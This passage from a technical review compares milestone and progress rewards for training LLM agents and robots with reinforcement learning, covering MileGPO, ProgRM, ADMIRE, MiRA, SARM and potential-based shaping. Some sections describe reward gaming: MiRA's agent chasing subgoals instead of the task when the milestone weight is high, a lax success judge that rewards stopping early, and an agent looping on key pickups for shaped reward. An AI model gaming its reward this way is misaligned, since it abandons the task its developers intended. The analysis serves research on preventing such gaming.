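The more recent *Back to the Definition* (Yao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gets higher scores from the same kind of graph without milestones. It assigns the last state of each finished run a value of 1 or 0 and passes these values backwards. The value of every other state is the average value of the states that followed it, weighted by how often each action occurred and slightly discounted. The basic credit for a step is the value after it minus the value before it.

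This gives no reward for looking at the map. If we ignore the discount, the start and the map both have a value of 0.5 in the eight-run example, the key has 0.8, and the open door and the window have 1. Taking the key therefore earns 0.3, and climbing through the window earns another 0.2. Coverage isn't part of the calculation, so being common doesn't raise a state's value.

With the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, Yao and colleagues report 97.4% on ALFWorld and 82.3% on WebShop. They trained separately from Qian and colleagues, so this isn't a controlled comparison, and training details can matter a lot. When Yao and colleagues removed one normalisation step from a simpler version of their method, its success on ALFWorld fell from 96.1% to 71.3%, a much larger difference than any between the methods in the table. Still, their scores make it doubtful that these two environments need explicit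 milestones. Milestones are easier for a person to check than such values, but MileGPO makes little use of that advantage because it derives new milestones from each group of runs.

### Few runs, and states that never recur

Eight runs are very few for estimating a success rate. Suppose a state has nothing to do with success, and five of the eight runs happen to visit it. If four runs succeed, there is a 1 in 14 chance that all four visited the state, which would give it the same initial score as the key. In a group with 30 such states, about two would get that score by luck on average. The problem is worse for states that only one run visited, because half of them would look as good as the window by luck, and MileGPO accepts a milestone on the evidence of a single run.

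One remedy is to collect more evidence where it is scarce. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) does this when a run reaches a state where an earlier action led to success. Its method starts a second branch there with that action and lets the agent continue on its own, which gives a direct comparison with the original run. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead keeps the noisy comparisons within a state and, for each decision, mixes them with the ordinary comparison of whole runs. The proportions depend on how improbable the agent's own response was.

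All the graph methods also need states to recur. States do recur in ALFWorld and WebShop, where about 74% of the steps that Qian and colleagues examined started from a state that several runs shared. Both environments describe each situation in standard wording, so a program can match the text exactly. Yao and colleagues note that exact matching fails when the state includes text the model has written, because the model words the same thing differently each time. In those cases, they merge states whose numerical representations are similar enough. A strict similarity threshold leaves few states to compare, while a loose one merges states that are different.

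Merging states that are actually different can create routes that don't exist. If the text describes only the corridor, an agent with the key and an agent without it appear to be in the same state. Suppose one run went from the map straight to the corridor, and another went from the corridor, with the key, to the open door. Merging the two corridor states creates a path to the door that skips the key, and the distance credit will favour this path even though no agent could follow it.

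Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, train a network to predict, from the history of a run so far, the chance that the agent will finish the task. They give each action credit for the changes in that prediction that follow it. This requires no matching of states, so no state has to occur twice. But such predictions can be poor. In the paper's tests of ordinary PPO, the value network, which predicts future reward, ranked alternative actions at close to chance for decisions far from the end of the run. The method therefore gives the success predictions less weight when they are unreliable, and ignores them when they are no better than always predicting the average success rate.

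## Milestones from the order of events in successful runs

MileGPO's success rates and coverage depend only on which states a run visited, so shuffling the steps of every run would not change them. But the order of the steps is also useful. An agent that has opened the door is further along than one that has only taken the key, and a list of events in the order successful runs reached them gives a rough measure of how far any run got.

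*PROGRM* (2025) builds such lists for agents that operate phone apps and uses them to train a progress reward model (ProgRM), which predicts from the run so far how much of the task is complete. The training labels come mostly from the agents' own successful runs, so nobody has to label individual steps by hand.

### From successful runs to a recipe

The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two runs is the longest list of actions that both runs contain in the same order, whatever else happens in between. A program can find its length by working through the runs one action at a time. If L(i, j) is the length for the first i actions of one run and the first j actions of the other, then

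L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1 if action i matches action j, and otherwise the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1).

Taps on a screen either match or don't, but two runs may search for the same article in different words. ProgRM therefore uses a "soft" longest common subsequence (LCS), in which a pair of typed texts counts according to how similar they are in meaning. A pair of "do nothing" actions counts for only 0.4, which allows for necessary waiting but gives more weight to actions that do something.

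The labelling has four steps:

1. The program groups the successful runs at a task so that any two runs in a group have a similarity above 0.6. Similarity is the length of the soft LCS divided by the length of the shorter run. A task can have several groups, ideally one for each way of doing it.
2. It extracts the LCS of each group and stores it as a "recipe". An exact LCS of many runs would take too long to compute, so the program finds the LCS of two runs, then the LCS of that result and the next run, and so on.
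3. Given any run, successful or not, it picks the recipe of which the run completed the largest share. The steps that match the recipe are the run's key steps.
4. A key step that matches position κ in a recipe of n actions gets the progress label κ/n. Every step between key steps gets the label of the key step before it.

### A recipe worked by hand

Suppose two runs of the key-and-door task succeed and a third fails after opening the door:

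| Step | Run A (succeeds) | Run B (succeeds) | Run C (fails) | Label for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | looks at map | looks at map | looks at map | 0.2 |
| 2 | takes key | goes to cellar | searches drawer | 0.2 |
| 3 | searches drawer | comes back up | takes key | 0.4 |
| 4 | searches cupboard | takes key | opens door | 0.6 |
| 5 | opens door | opens door | turns back | 0.6 |
| 6 | enters hall | enters hall | goes to cellar | 0.6 |
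| 7 | crosses porch | takes side passage | comes back up | 0.6 |
| 8 | reaches exit | reaches exit | searches cupboard | 0.6 |

Runs A and B both contain map, key, door, hall and exit in that order, which is the longest ordered list they share. Their similarity is 5/8, or 0.625, which is just enough to put them in one group. The recipe has five actions, so each one adds 0.2.

Run C matches the first three. The reward at each step is the increase in progress since the previous step, so with perfect predictions run C earns 0.2 each for the map, the key and the door, and nothing for the rest. Dropping the key and taking it again wouldn't raise the label either, because the recipe contains the key only once.

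However, the map brings as much reward as the door because the program makes recipes only from successful runs. This is the same problem of selection on success, and the program lacks even MileGPO's partial correction for it.

Suppose a third successful run looks at the map, crosses the room, climbs through the window and reaches the exit at step 4. It shares only the map and the exit with run A, so the similarity is 2/4 and the run gets its own group. The recipe for a group of one is the whole run, so the agent can earn full progress by either route. But if the agent had gone straight from the map to the window, the run would have had three steps and a similarity of 2/3. All three successful runs would then be in one group, with a recipe of just "map, exit", and run C would get 0.5 for looking at the map and nothing for the key or the door. Short runs are easy to group wrongly because the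 formula divides by the length of the shorter run. Such an extreme grouping error is less likely on a phone, where the successful runs in the training data averaged about 14 steps.

### Results in the WikiHow app

The researchers tested ProgRM on WikiHow, a benchmark in which an agent has to find articles in a how-to app, bookmark or rate them, and answer questions about them. Unusually, WikiHow comes with hand-made milestones, so the researchers could train one version of ProgRM on labels from those milestones and another on labels from extracted recipes.

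The researchers used 10,438 runs, some collected from two language models and others synthetic. For example, they made extra failures by pairing one task's instructions with another task's actions. When the models had never succeeded at a task, the researchers wrote a successful run by hand.

All the trained agents in the table began by imitating successful runs. The outcome reward model is a network that predicts whether a run succeeded. The progress error is the average gap between predicted and true progress at the environment's milestones, with the true values spaced evenly from 0 to 1.

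| Training | Success rate on 150 test tasks | Progress error |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 56.0% | not applicable |
| Then outcome reward model | 58.7% | 0.171 |
| Then ProgRM with extracted recipes | 59.3% | 0.126 |
| Then ProgRM with the environment's milestones | 62.0% | 0.036 |

Agents trained with extracted recipes completed 89 of 150 tasks, against 88 for those trained with the outcome reward model, a difference that could easily be chance. Using the environment's milestones raised the total to 93. Other choices mattered as much or more. Training the best version for about 50% longer raised its success rate to 67.3%, while measuring progress over three steps instead of one lowered it to 54.0%. The clearest benefit was that agents trained with ProgRM were much less likely to get stuck repeating useless actions, which makes sense because repetition brings no progress.

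Extraction found roughly the right steps, but the milestones a person had written were better, and the progress errors suggest why extraction helped so little. Both versions of ProgRM use the same network, so the gap between 0.126 and 0.036 must come from the labels. Part of the gap comes from how the milestones are spaced. If a designer's milestones for our task were the key, the door and the exit, the door would be at 0.67, while the recipe puts it at 0.6 because it also counts the map and the hall. The test therefore favours the version trained on the designer's own list. But the researchers also blame the extraction, citing imperfect matching and meaningless actions, such as scrolling, that remain in the data. The recipe-trained model also misclassified failures as successes more often, sometimes giving a high score to a thumbs-down when the task asked for a thumbs-up.

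### Progress measured by the clock

A much simpler label is the fraction of the run that has elapsed, t/T for step t of a run with T steps. This would label taking the key 0.25 in run A and 0.5 in run B. Searching the drawer in run A would count as progress, and a failed run would have no sensible label because it never reaches the end. Yet several earlier methods based their milestones on elapsed time, and some worked very well.

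In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) placed a checkpoint every 16 frames along a single video of a person playing an Atari game. The agent earned a reward of 0.5 whenever its screen was similar enough to the next checkpoint or the one after that. The videos differed from the agent's version of the game in colour, resolution and timing, so the researchers first trained a network to represent matching moments similarly. The network learned by predicting the time between two frames, and between a frame and a short audio clip.

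One of the games, Montezuma's Revenge, starts with a key-and-door task of its own. The player fetches a key and then returns past the starting point, passing the same location early and late in the route. An ordered list of checkpoints can distinguish the outward trip from the return, which a reward for simply being at that location couldn't do. Without a video, the agent never scored a point. With the checkpoint rewards alone it averaged 37,233 points, and with the game's own rewards added it averaged 58,175, compared with 4,743 for an average human player.

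The drawback is that the agent has to follow that player's route. It can take small shortcuts by skipping one checkpoint at a time, but a different route earns no reward until it rejoins the player's. For a key-and-door agent with a video of run A, the window would provide at most the reward at the exit.

In *Learning from Trajectories via Subgoal Discovery*, Paul, van Baar and Roy-Chowdhury (2019) cut each expert run into a fixed number of parts of equal duration and trained a network to predict, from a state alone, which part it belonged to. With four parts, the key falls in part 1 of run A and part 2 of run B, so the network is trained on the same state with two different labels and can't fit both. They then relabelled every run with the network's predictions, using dynamic time warping, which aligns two sequences that differ in speed, to keep the parts in order. They alternated training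 and relabelling until few labels changed.

The agent then earned a reward for moving from one part to a later one. Paul and colleagues compared this with a continuous reward based on a value function fitted to the same expert runs. In simulation, they tested agents on rolling a ball through a maze, walking a four-legged robot to a target, and walking the same robot through a maze. Agents trained with the discrete subgoals solved all three tasks. Agents trained with the value-based reward showed no sign of learning in either maze, and only matched the subgoal agents on the open-ground task. The researchers attribute this to errors in the value function. When it is fitted to a few hundred long runs, its estimates for early states are poor, and an agent that follows them gets stuck. Identifying which part of the task a state belongs to requires much less precision.

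The learned parts can still mislead the agent in states the experts never visited. When the expert runs in the ball maze were too efficient to cover many states, the agent stayed trapped in the outermost ring. Paul and colleagues fixed this with a second network that detects unfamiliar states and assigns them no progress.

In *Learning About Progress from Experts* (2023), Bruce, Anand and colleagues relied on the volume of data to average out wasted time. They used 16,478 recorded sessions by ten top players of NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. Their network takes two screens from the same session and predicts the logarithm of the number of steps between them, with a minus sign if the second came earlier. The agent's extra reward is the predicted progress over its last eight steps.

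Averaging can recover the direction of the goal even from very poor demonstrations. In a toy grid, Bruce and colleagues trained the network on a demonstrator that moved at random 97.5% of the time, and its predictions still pointed towards the goal. In NetHack, their agent succeeded on four tasks on which the competing methods earned no reward. One of these tasks was to find a character several levels down in the dungeon.

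The network could predict elapsed time from any clock on the screen without learning anything about the game, so the researchers had to remove the turn counter. They also note that the approach doesn't suit cyclic tasks or tasks like balancing a pole, where success means that nothing changes.

### Stages for robots

Elapsed time can be a poor measure of progress in folding a T-shirt, because one demonstrator may flatten the shirt in a few movements while another may need many. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *SARM* that with labels based on elapsed time, a fully flattened shirt could have a progress value anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

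To solve this, they have people mark where each named subtask begins and ends. The program then calculates the average share of time each subtask takes across all demonstrations and uses these averages to set the progress value at each boundary. If subtask k takes an average share α_k, and the earlier subtasks together take P, then a frame a fraction τ of the way through subtask k gets the label P + α_k τ.

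In runs A and B, getting the key takes 2/8 and 4/8 of the time, opening the door takes 3/8 and 1/8, and leaving takes 3/8 in both. The averages are 3/8, 2/8 and 3/8. Taking the key therefore has a progress value of 0.375 in both runs, and opening the door has 0.625. Time still determines the labels within a subtask, but a slow search for the key no longer shifts everything after it. (The researchers discarded demonstrations that didn't contain the full list of subtasks, so the window run wouldn't have counted.)

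SARM uses one network to identify the current subtask and another to estimate progress within it. It correctly sorted 35 of 36 real robot runs into successes, partial successes and failures, compared with 27 for ReWiND, an earlier model trained on time-based labels. Both models also train on demonstrations played partly in reverse. When SARM was trained without these reversed demonstrations, its error on human demonstrations barely changed, but it sorted only 30 of the robot runs correctly, because its training data had no examples of progress being lost.

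Chen, Yu and colleagues then used the predicted progress to decide which parts of 200 hours of demonstrations a robot should imitate most. This is weighted imitation, not reinforcement learning, but it tests whether the progress predictions are useful. The robot folded a flattened shirt in 10 of 12 trials and a crumpled one in 8 of 12. With plain imitation of the same data, it folded the flattened shirt once and the crumpled one never. With weighting by ReWiND's estimates, it succeeded 6 and 3 times, respectively. When it imitated only the demonstrations that took under two minutes, it folded the flattened shirt 7 times but never the crumpled one, so speed alone was a poor guide to which demonstrations to copy.

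Having to define and mark subtasks for every new task is a drawback. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) replace these subtasks in *SARM2* with 21 movements that recur in many tasks, such as pulling and pouring. Their model goes back to predicting the share of time remaining, which they found easier to adapt to runs of different lengths, but it also receives the current movement as an input. A robot that practised with these rewards improved from 58% to 100% at folding shorts and from 50% to 90% at cleaning a whiteboard. *Grana* (2026) keeps SARM's sum of completed subtasks and progress within the current one, but accepts subtask descriptions in ordinary language instead of a fixed list.

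### When order matters, and when it doesn't

A model that estimates progress mainly from the current image can miss a skipped step. If a robot has to put an object in a drawer and close it, closing the empty drawer looks like success. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) address this in *RoboLongR* by swapping segments of successful demonstrations, so that the drawer closes before the object goes in. They label every frame from the first misplaced one onwards as zero progress, and give the network a memory of earlier frames so that it can distinguish the two orders.

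The resulting model scored the correct order above a shuffled one in 90% of pairs, compared with 55% for ReWiND, which is barely better than guessing. When used as the reward for reinforcement learning on 18 simulated tasks, it led to an average success rate of 31.8%, compared with 22.6% for ReWiND. Without the shuffled demonstrations, the success rate fell to 24.3%, so they seem to account for most of the lead over ReWiND. The lead was 14.2 percentage points on tasks with strict prerequisites and 4.2 points on tasks such as setting a table, where the robot can place things in almost any order.

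Shuffling also creates false negatives, as Chen, Cao and colleagues acknowledge. A fork and a knife can be placed in either order, but if the demonstration placed the knife first, a shuffled version with the fork first gets zero from that point on. The shaping method in Okudo and Yamada's *Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (2021) can in principle use subgoals with several valid orders, but their experiments use human-supplied subgoals in a single fixed order.

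ProgRM's recipes are somewhat less affected by this. In the example of the door with a bolt, if run A slides the bolt back before taking the key and run B takes the key first, their LCS can include the key or the bolt but not both, so the recipe loses a useful step. If both runs take the key first, the recipe includes both steps, and a later run that starts with the bolt will match only one of them. But the label depends on the position in the recipe, not the number of steps matched, so that run catches up as soon as it opens the door. By then the agent has received the same total reward, but some of it was credited to the wrong step.

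## Milestones written by a language model

Language models can write a plausible list of milestones from a single run, or even from the task description alone, because they have much of the same general knowledge as people. If an agent took the key, searched a drawer and a cupboard, and then opened the door, a person watching would know which of these steps mattered without comparing the run with others, because they know what keys are for.

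ADMIRE, Zheng and colleagues' method for agents that operate phones, makes its lists of milestones from the agent's successful runs, whereas MiRA, Google DeepMind's method for web agents, makes them before the agent has tried the task. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) revises their earlier account of MiRA and adds several experiments.

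### ADMIRE: a checklist from one success

When the agent first succeeds at a task, Zheng and colleagues give GPT-4o the goal, a description of each action and the screenshots. They instruct it to ignore redundant steps, return a short, ordered list of distinct stages, and replace details with placeholders, so that "Sofia Lopez" becomes "a name". The agents train on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks that fills in such details at random, and the placeholders let the same list apply when the name changes. But the list no longer specifies which name the agent should type.

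Given the key-and-door run above, GPT-4o would probably write "take the key, open the door, reach the exit". It could leave out looking at the map on the wall even if every successful run began that way, which methods that count or align successful runs can't do. But it would be relying on what maps are usually for, so it might drop a necessary step if this map had the door code printed on it.

When a later run succeeds, GPT-4o receives the new run along with the existing list. By default it keeps the list, and it should make changes only if the new run clearly shows steps that are more minimal, precise or effective. A four-step run through the window would probably qualify, and the list would become "climb through the window, reach the exit".

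ADMIRE uses a small text model to match the agent's actions against the list of milestones. The agent can earn credit only for the next unmatched milestone, so it can't get credit for a later one before reaching those that come earlier.

However, the pointer allows full milestone credit for only one route at a time. With the original list, an agent that climbs through the window never matches "take the key", so the pointer stays there and even reaching the exit earns no milestone credit. After the revision, an agent that uses the door has the same problem. Both agents still receive the outcome reward. *StainFlow* (2026), which uses ADMIRE as a baseline, argues that ADMIRE's lists can miss real progress when the agent takes a shortcut, enters an app another way or does things in a different order, and that they can be incomplete or inaccurate when there are few early successes.

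A single missed match also blocks everything after it, unless the agent happens to repeat the step.

### Coverage, quality and cost

ADMIRE has a milestone list for a task only once the agent has succeeded at it. The agent had solved 83.8% of tasks at least once by epoch 100, 89.7% by epoch 200 and 92.7% by the end of training. These figures don't measure the quality of the lists.

Zheng and colleagues had human experts rate the milestones saved at the end of training for accuracy, sensible ordering and the right level of detail. The average rating was 4.42 out of 5, and 87.7% of the samples scored 4 or 5. Fewer than 5% received the lowest score, which was for lists that mentioned nonexistent buttons or put the steps in a nonsensical order. A list that describes only one way to complete the task could still get full marks on all three criteria, even if there are other ways.

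ADMIRE also adds little training time. An epoch took about 188 seconds on average, compared with 167 seconds with an outcome reward and 388 seconds with a process reward. The process reward required a call to GPT-4o at every step of every run to judge whether the step was helpful. ADMIRE calls GPT-4o only to write or revise a list of milestones and uses the much smaller text model to match steps against it.

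### ADMIRE's results on phones

Zheng and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of an open model. They tested the agents on AndroidWorld and on MobileMiniWob++, a set of 92 shorter tasks that they hadn't used for training.

| Reward used in training | AndroidWorld, 3B | AndroidWorld, 7B | MobileMiniWob++, 3B | MobileMiniWob++, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 18.1% | 32.8% | 52.1% | 57.6% |
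| Outcome reward | 26.7% | 39.7% | 55.6% | 51.1% |
| Process reward | 27.5% | 36.2% | 54.3% | 58.8% |
| ADMIRE | 31.0% | 44.0% | 57.6% | 61.1% |

On AndroidWorld, the models trained with milestones beat the base models by more than 10 percentage points, the gain the paper emphasizes. Training with the plain outcome reward alone produced more than half of that gain. Milestones added 4.3 points at each model size, or five of the 116 tasks. The smaller model solved 36 tasks instead of 31, and the larger one solved 51 instead of 46.

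Zheng and colleagues also argue that ADMIRE is especially useful on long tasks. On the tasks that AndroidWorld classes as hard, the larger model succeeded 19.0% of the time with ADMIRE, 9.5% with the outcome reward and 14.3% with the process reward. These percentages correspond to four, two and three tasks out of 21, which is too few to support the argument. (The breakdown by difficulty also implies that the outcome-trained agent solved at most 42 tasks in total, not 46, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong.)

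The results from other environments are more reassuring because they are consistent. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on ALFWorld and WebShop using GRPO and two related algorithms, ADMIRE had the highest success rate in all six combinations of environment and algorithm. It beat the better of the two baselines by between 1.5 and 8.3 points. Its best ALFWorld result, 87.5%, is below the 94.6% that MileGPO reached with a model of the same size, although different teams trained the two models.

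A score of 44.0% on AndroidWorld was good for a small model at the time. In the same comparison, GPT-4o scored 34.5% and Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, scored 41.0%. Much stronger models have since replaced both.

### MiRA: subgoals before the first attempt

Wang and colleagues generate MiRA's milestones, which they call subgoals, without using a successful run. They give Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) the task instruction and a screenshot of the starting page, and ask for exactly four steps. They also include two worked examples for each type of website, in shuffled order so that the model doesn't copy a fixed sequence of actions.

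For the task of creating a public project on a code-hosting site and adding three members, the model wrote:

1. Navigate to the page for new projects.
2. Enter the name and make the project public.
3. Finalize the project.
4. Add the three people on the members page.

Other lists are less convincing. When the task is to like every post by a certain user, the third subgoal is to like the first post, and the fourth and last is to like all the others, so the last subgoal might contain most of the work. For a question about recent Xbox controllers, which the paper classes as a shopping-site task, the first subgoal is to search Wikipedia. An agent that searched the shop instead might find the answer without completing that subgoal.

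A list of four subgoals is a compromise. Wang and colleagues repeated their test of how well subgoals predict success, using lists of three to six subgoals. The share of subgoals completed predicted success better as the lists grew, and the AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.87. But successful runs were less likely to complete every subgoal on a list of six than on a list of three.

The lists also helped without any training. When Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as the web agent and checked its progress against its subgoals as it went, its success rate on 165 web tasks rose from 23.0% to 32.1%. This suggests that the subgoals contain useful information, although some of the gain may have come from the extra reflection.

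### From subgoals to progress labels

In the next stage, MiRA learns to measure progress from successful runs. Wang and colleagues collected runs on 1,237 tasks from two web agents already trained with reinforcement learning. They kept only successful runs of fewer than 15 steps and discarded any in which the agent had repeated the same action more than five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged which subgoals the agent had completed by each step.

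This gives a few steps at which the count goes up. To label the steps in between, MiRA draws a straight line from one completed subgoal to the next. If a task has K subgoals and the agent completes subgoal j at step t_j, then a later step t, up to the completion of the next subgoal, gets the progress label

p_t = (j + (t − t_j) / (t_{j+1} − t_j)) / K.

The start counts as j = 0 at step 0. For the last stretch only, MiRA draws the line to the end of the run instead of to the step at which the agent completed the last subgoal.

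In the paper's example, an agent completes its three subgoals at steps 2, 4 and 6 of a nine-step run. It uses the last three steps to scroll, check its work and exit.

| Step | What happens | Progress label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0 |
| 1 | | 0.17 |
| 2 | first subgoal complete | 0.33 |
| 3 | | 0.50 |
| 4 | second subgoal complete | 0.67 |
| 5 | | 0.73 |
| 6 | third subgoal complete | 0.80 |
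| 7 | | 0.87 |
| 8 | | 0.93 |
| 9 | run ends | 1.00 |

Step 7, for example, is three-fifths of the way from step 4 to step 9, so its label is (2 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.87. If the line had ended at step 6 instead, the label would have reached 1 there, and the agent could not have raised it further by finishing properly.

With straight lines between subgoals, the label rises even at steps that don't help, as it does when labels are based on elapsed time. Suppose the subgoals are taking a key, opening a door and reaching the exit, and an agent completes them at steps 2, 5 and 8. If it searches a drawer at step 3 and a cupboard at step 4, the label rises from 0.33 to 0.44 and then to 0.56, although neither search helped. ProgRM would leave the label unchanged at such steps. The completed subgoals limit the error, since the label cannot pass 0.67 before the door is open, however long the agent searches.

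The labels also weight every subgoal equally, regardless of its length or difficulty. Wang and colleagues suggest that future versions account for difficulty.

### Separate critics for progress and success

Only the successful runs that MiRA has already collected have labels, so Wang and colleagues train a network called the potential critic to predict labels for new runs. It takes the task instruction, the actions so far and the current page, and returns a number from 0 to 1. During reinforcement learning, the agent gets a small extra reward when this number goes up and loses some reward when it goes down. The critic keeps learning from new successful runs as the agent trains.

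A second network, the value critic, predicts whether the run will succeed. It trains on every step of each run, labelled 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. A language model trained to detect success makes the final judgement.

The value critic's estimate for "has the key" should therefore rise as the agent improves, while the potential critic's estimate should stay near one third, because taking the key is the first of three subgoals.

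Wang and colleagues tested the use of separate critics by training a single critic on the outcome and extra progress rewards combined. It predicted success less well than a value critic trained on outcomes alone (AUROC 0.70 versus 0.78). The agent's success rate was 32.8% with the combined critic and 36.4% with separate ones.

The potential critic never trains on failures, which may be a weakness. The researchers argue that failed runs would blur the link between the labels and real progress. But the critic has to score many failed runs, including long loops of the kind they removed from its initial training data. SARM, which estimates progress for robots, was worse at telling successes from failures when its training data contained no examples of lost progress, and the critic could have the same problem.

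### How much the milestone reward contributes

WebArena-Lite consists of 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a forum, a shop and a map. Gemma3-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, improved from 6.4% to 43.0% on these tasks. Several kinds of training contributed to this improvement, and the table shows them separately, along with results from the full WebArena benchmark, which has 812 tasks. WebRL is an earlier reinforcement learning method that uses the agent's failures to generate new training tasks.

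| Training of Gemma3-12B | WebArena-Lite | Full WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | not reported |
| Imitation of successful runs | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| Imitation, then WebRL | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| Imitation, then MiRA without the potential critic | about 35% | not reported |
| Imitation, then full MiRA | 43.0% | 30.4% |

Imitation accounts for 24.5 of the 36.6 points. Reinforcement learning without milestones adds about 4, and the milestone reward adds roughly another 8, or about 13 tasks. The version without the potential critic is the best test of the milestone reward because the rest of the method stays the same, and its result is averaged over three trials. Other parts of the method mattered at least as much. When Wang and colleagues kept the milestone reward but changed the formula for updating the agent, success fell to about 33%.

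MiRA's advantage over WebRL was much smaller with Llama 3.1 8B. MiRA reached 41.2% and WebRL 38.8%, each with a standard error of a little over one point, so the difference could be due to chance. The WebRL paper had reported 42.4% for the same model in its own test setup.

The improvement also varied by website. Gemma scored much higher when trained with MiRA than with WebRL on the code-hosting site (56.7% against 43.3%) and on the shop's administration pages (54.3% against 40.0%). The researchers attribute this to the strict order such tasks require. On the map tasks, both methods scored 30.8%.

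The size of the extra reward was critical. In a separate set of experiments, Wang and colleagues multiplied it by different weights:

| Weight of the milestone reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

At weights of 0.5 and above, the agent did worse than with no milestone reward. The researchers attribute this to the agent learning to complete subgoals at the expense of the actual task. They chose the weight of 0.3 using WebArena-Lite tasks, so the headline result may be slightly inflated.

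MiRA also changed how the agent failed. The share of runs in which it got stuck in a loop fell from about 33% after imitation to about 21%, but the share in which it stopped with a wrong result rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues see this as progress, since the agent now gets to the end before making a mistake. They also acknowledge that the model judging success often checks only whether the agent reached the right page, not whether its answer is correct, which would encourage the agent to stop too soon.

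### Starting without a success

ADMIRE can't provide milestones for a task until the agent has solved it once. The agent never solved 7.3% of the tasks during training, so it received no milestones for them, although these are presumably the tasks where it most needed help.

Zheng and colleagues reduced the problem by giving both models some training before reinforcement learning. The agent can also improve on a hard task by learning from easier ones, which probably explains why coverage kept rising. Otherwise, someone has to supply a first success or write the list by hand.

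MiRA has subgoals for every task from the start. Its potential critic learns from successes on many different tasks, so it can also score runs on a task that no agent has solved. The paper doesn't test such tasks separately, so the critic's accuracy on them is unknown.

But MiRA needs successful runs to label. Wang and colleagues had two trained agents to provide them, and their own agent could already solve 31% of the tasks when reinforcement learning began. In a new environment with no competent agent, they would have had subgoals but few successful runs. They also concede that the extra reward helps little when the agent can't reach even the first subgoal. At the start of their training, the agent typically completed one or two subgoals and then stalled, and credit for partial progress should help most in that situation.

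### What each system needs and what a person can check

| | ADMIRE | MiRA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the milestones | A successful run at the same task | The task instruction and the starting page |
| Other use of successful runs | Revising the list | Training the potential critic |
| Work for the large language model | Writing and revising lists | Writing subgoals and checking them at each step |
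| Additional networks to train | None | A potential critic and a value critic |
| Source of the reward during a run | A match between an action and a milestone | A change in the potential critic's prediction |

A person can read and correct the lists in both systems, and could spot the Wikipedia subgoal in seconds.

ADMIRE's rewards are easier to trace. For any milestone reward, a person can look up the action, the milestone and the similarity between them, and can edit a wrong milestone before the next run. However, the match depends on a description of the agent's action, not its result. If the agent taps "Save" and the phone shows an error, the description may still match the milestone. MiRA's subgoal checker also uses the current page, so it is more likely to detect the error.

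In MiRA, the agent's reward is a learned score from a network with 12 billion parameters. The milestones make the network's training data easier to check because a person can inspect the subgoals and labels, but they cannot check the reasons for a particular reward. Correcting a subgoal has no effect until someone relabels the runs and retrains the network. Wang and colleagues describe the method as a partly supervised form of process reward model.

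## When added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Wang and colleagues found that MiRA's agent did worse with a heavily weighted milestone reward than with none. If the extra reward is large enough, collecting it can become the highest-scoring behavior, and then even a perfect learner ends up with the wrong policy. Ng and colleagues' potential-based shaping prevents this by ensuring that a policy that is best under the task's own rewards stays best after shaping, regardless of the milestones or their weight.

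### A loop with and without a potential

Suppose a designer pays the key-and-door agent 0.2 every time it picks up the key and 0.2 for opening the door, on top of the 1 for reaching the exit. Take the moment just before the agent first picks up the key, with γ = 0.95. If the agent finishes in the ordinary way, it opens the door three steps after taking the key and reaches the exit three steps after that, which is worth

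0.2 + 0.95³ × 0.2 + 0.95⁶ × 1 ≈ 1.11.

If it picks up the key, drops it and picks it up again for ever, it earns 0.2 on every other step:

0.2 + 0.95² × 0.2 + 0.95⁴ × 0.2 + … = 0.2 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 2.05.

The loop is worth almost twice as much as finishing. It becomes worth more than finishing only at the eighth pick-up, so the problem wouldn't appear under a short time limit.

A potential, written Φ, gives each state a number. Here it can be the share of the three milestones (key, door, exit) that the agent has completed, which is 0 at the start, 1/3 while the agent holds the key, and 2/3 once the door is open. For a step from state s to state s′, potential-based shaping pays

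F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Picking up the key now earns a reward of 0.95 × 1/3, or about 0.317. Dropping it one step later gives a reward of −1/3, which is discounted to −0.95 × 1/3. The two rewards therefore sum to exactly zero, however often the agent repeats the cycle.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem is that adding F to the rewards leaves the set of best policies unchanged, for any potential. The proof consists of adding up the shaping rewards along a run. For a run of three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted sum is

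(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the two ends remain. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. For a run of N steps,

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The last term is the same for every run from the same start. The term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to nothing if the run goes on for ever, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the run ends, the term is zero as long as the final state has a potential of zero. Shaping then subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return of every run, which can't change their order. The same argument works from any later state s, where every possible continuation loses Φ(s), so the best action there is still the best. Nor does the order of the worse policies change, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. (Without discounting,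 γᴺ doesn't shrink. Ng and colleagues then assume that every policy eventually reaches a final state, and give that state a potential of zero.)

The ordinary run through the door shows the arithmetic:

| Step | What happens | Potential afterwards | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | walks to the key | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | takes the key | 1/3 | 0.317 |
| 3–4 | walks to the door | 1/3 | −0.017 each |
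| 5 | opens the door | 2/3 | 0.300 |
| 6–7 | walks to the exit | 2/3 | −0.033 each |
| 8 | reaches the exit, run ends | 0 | −0.667 |

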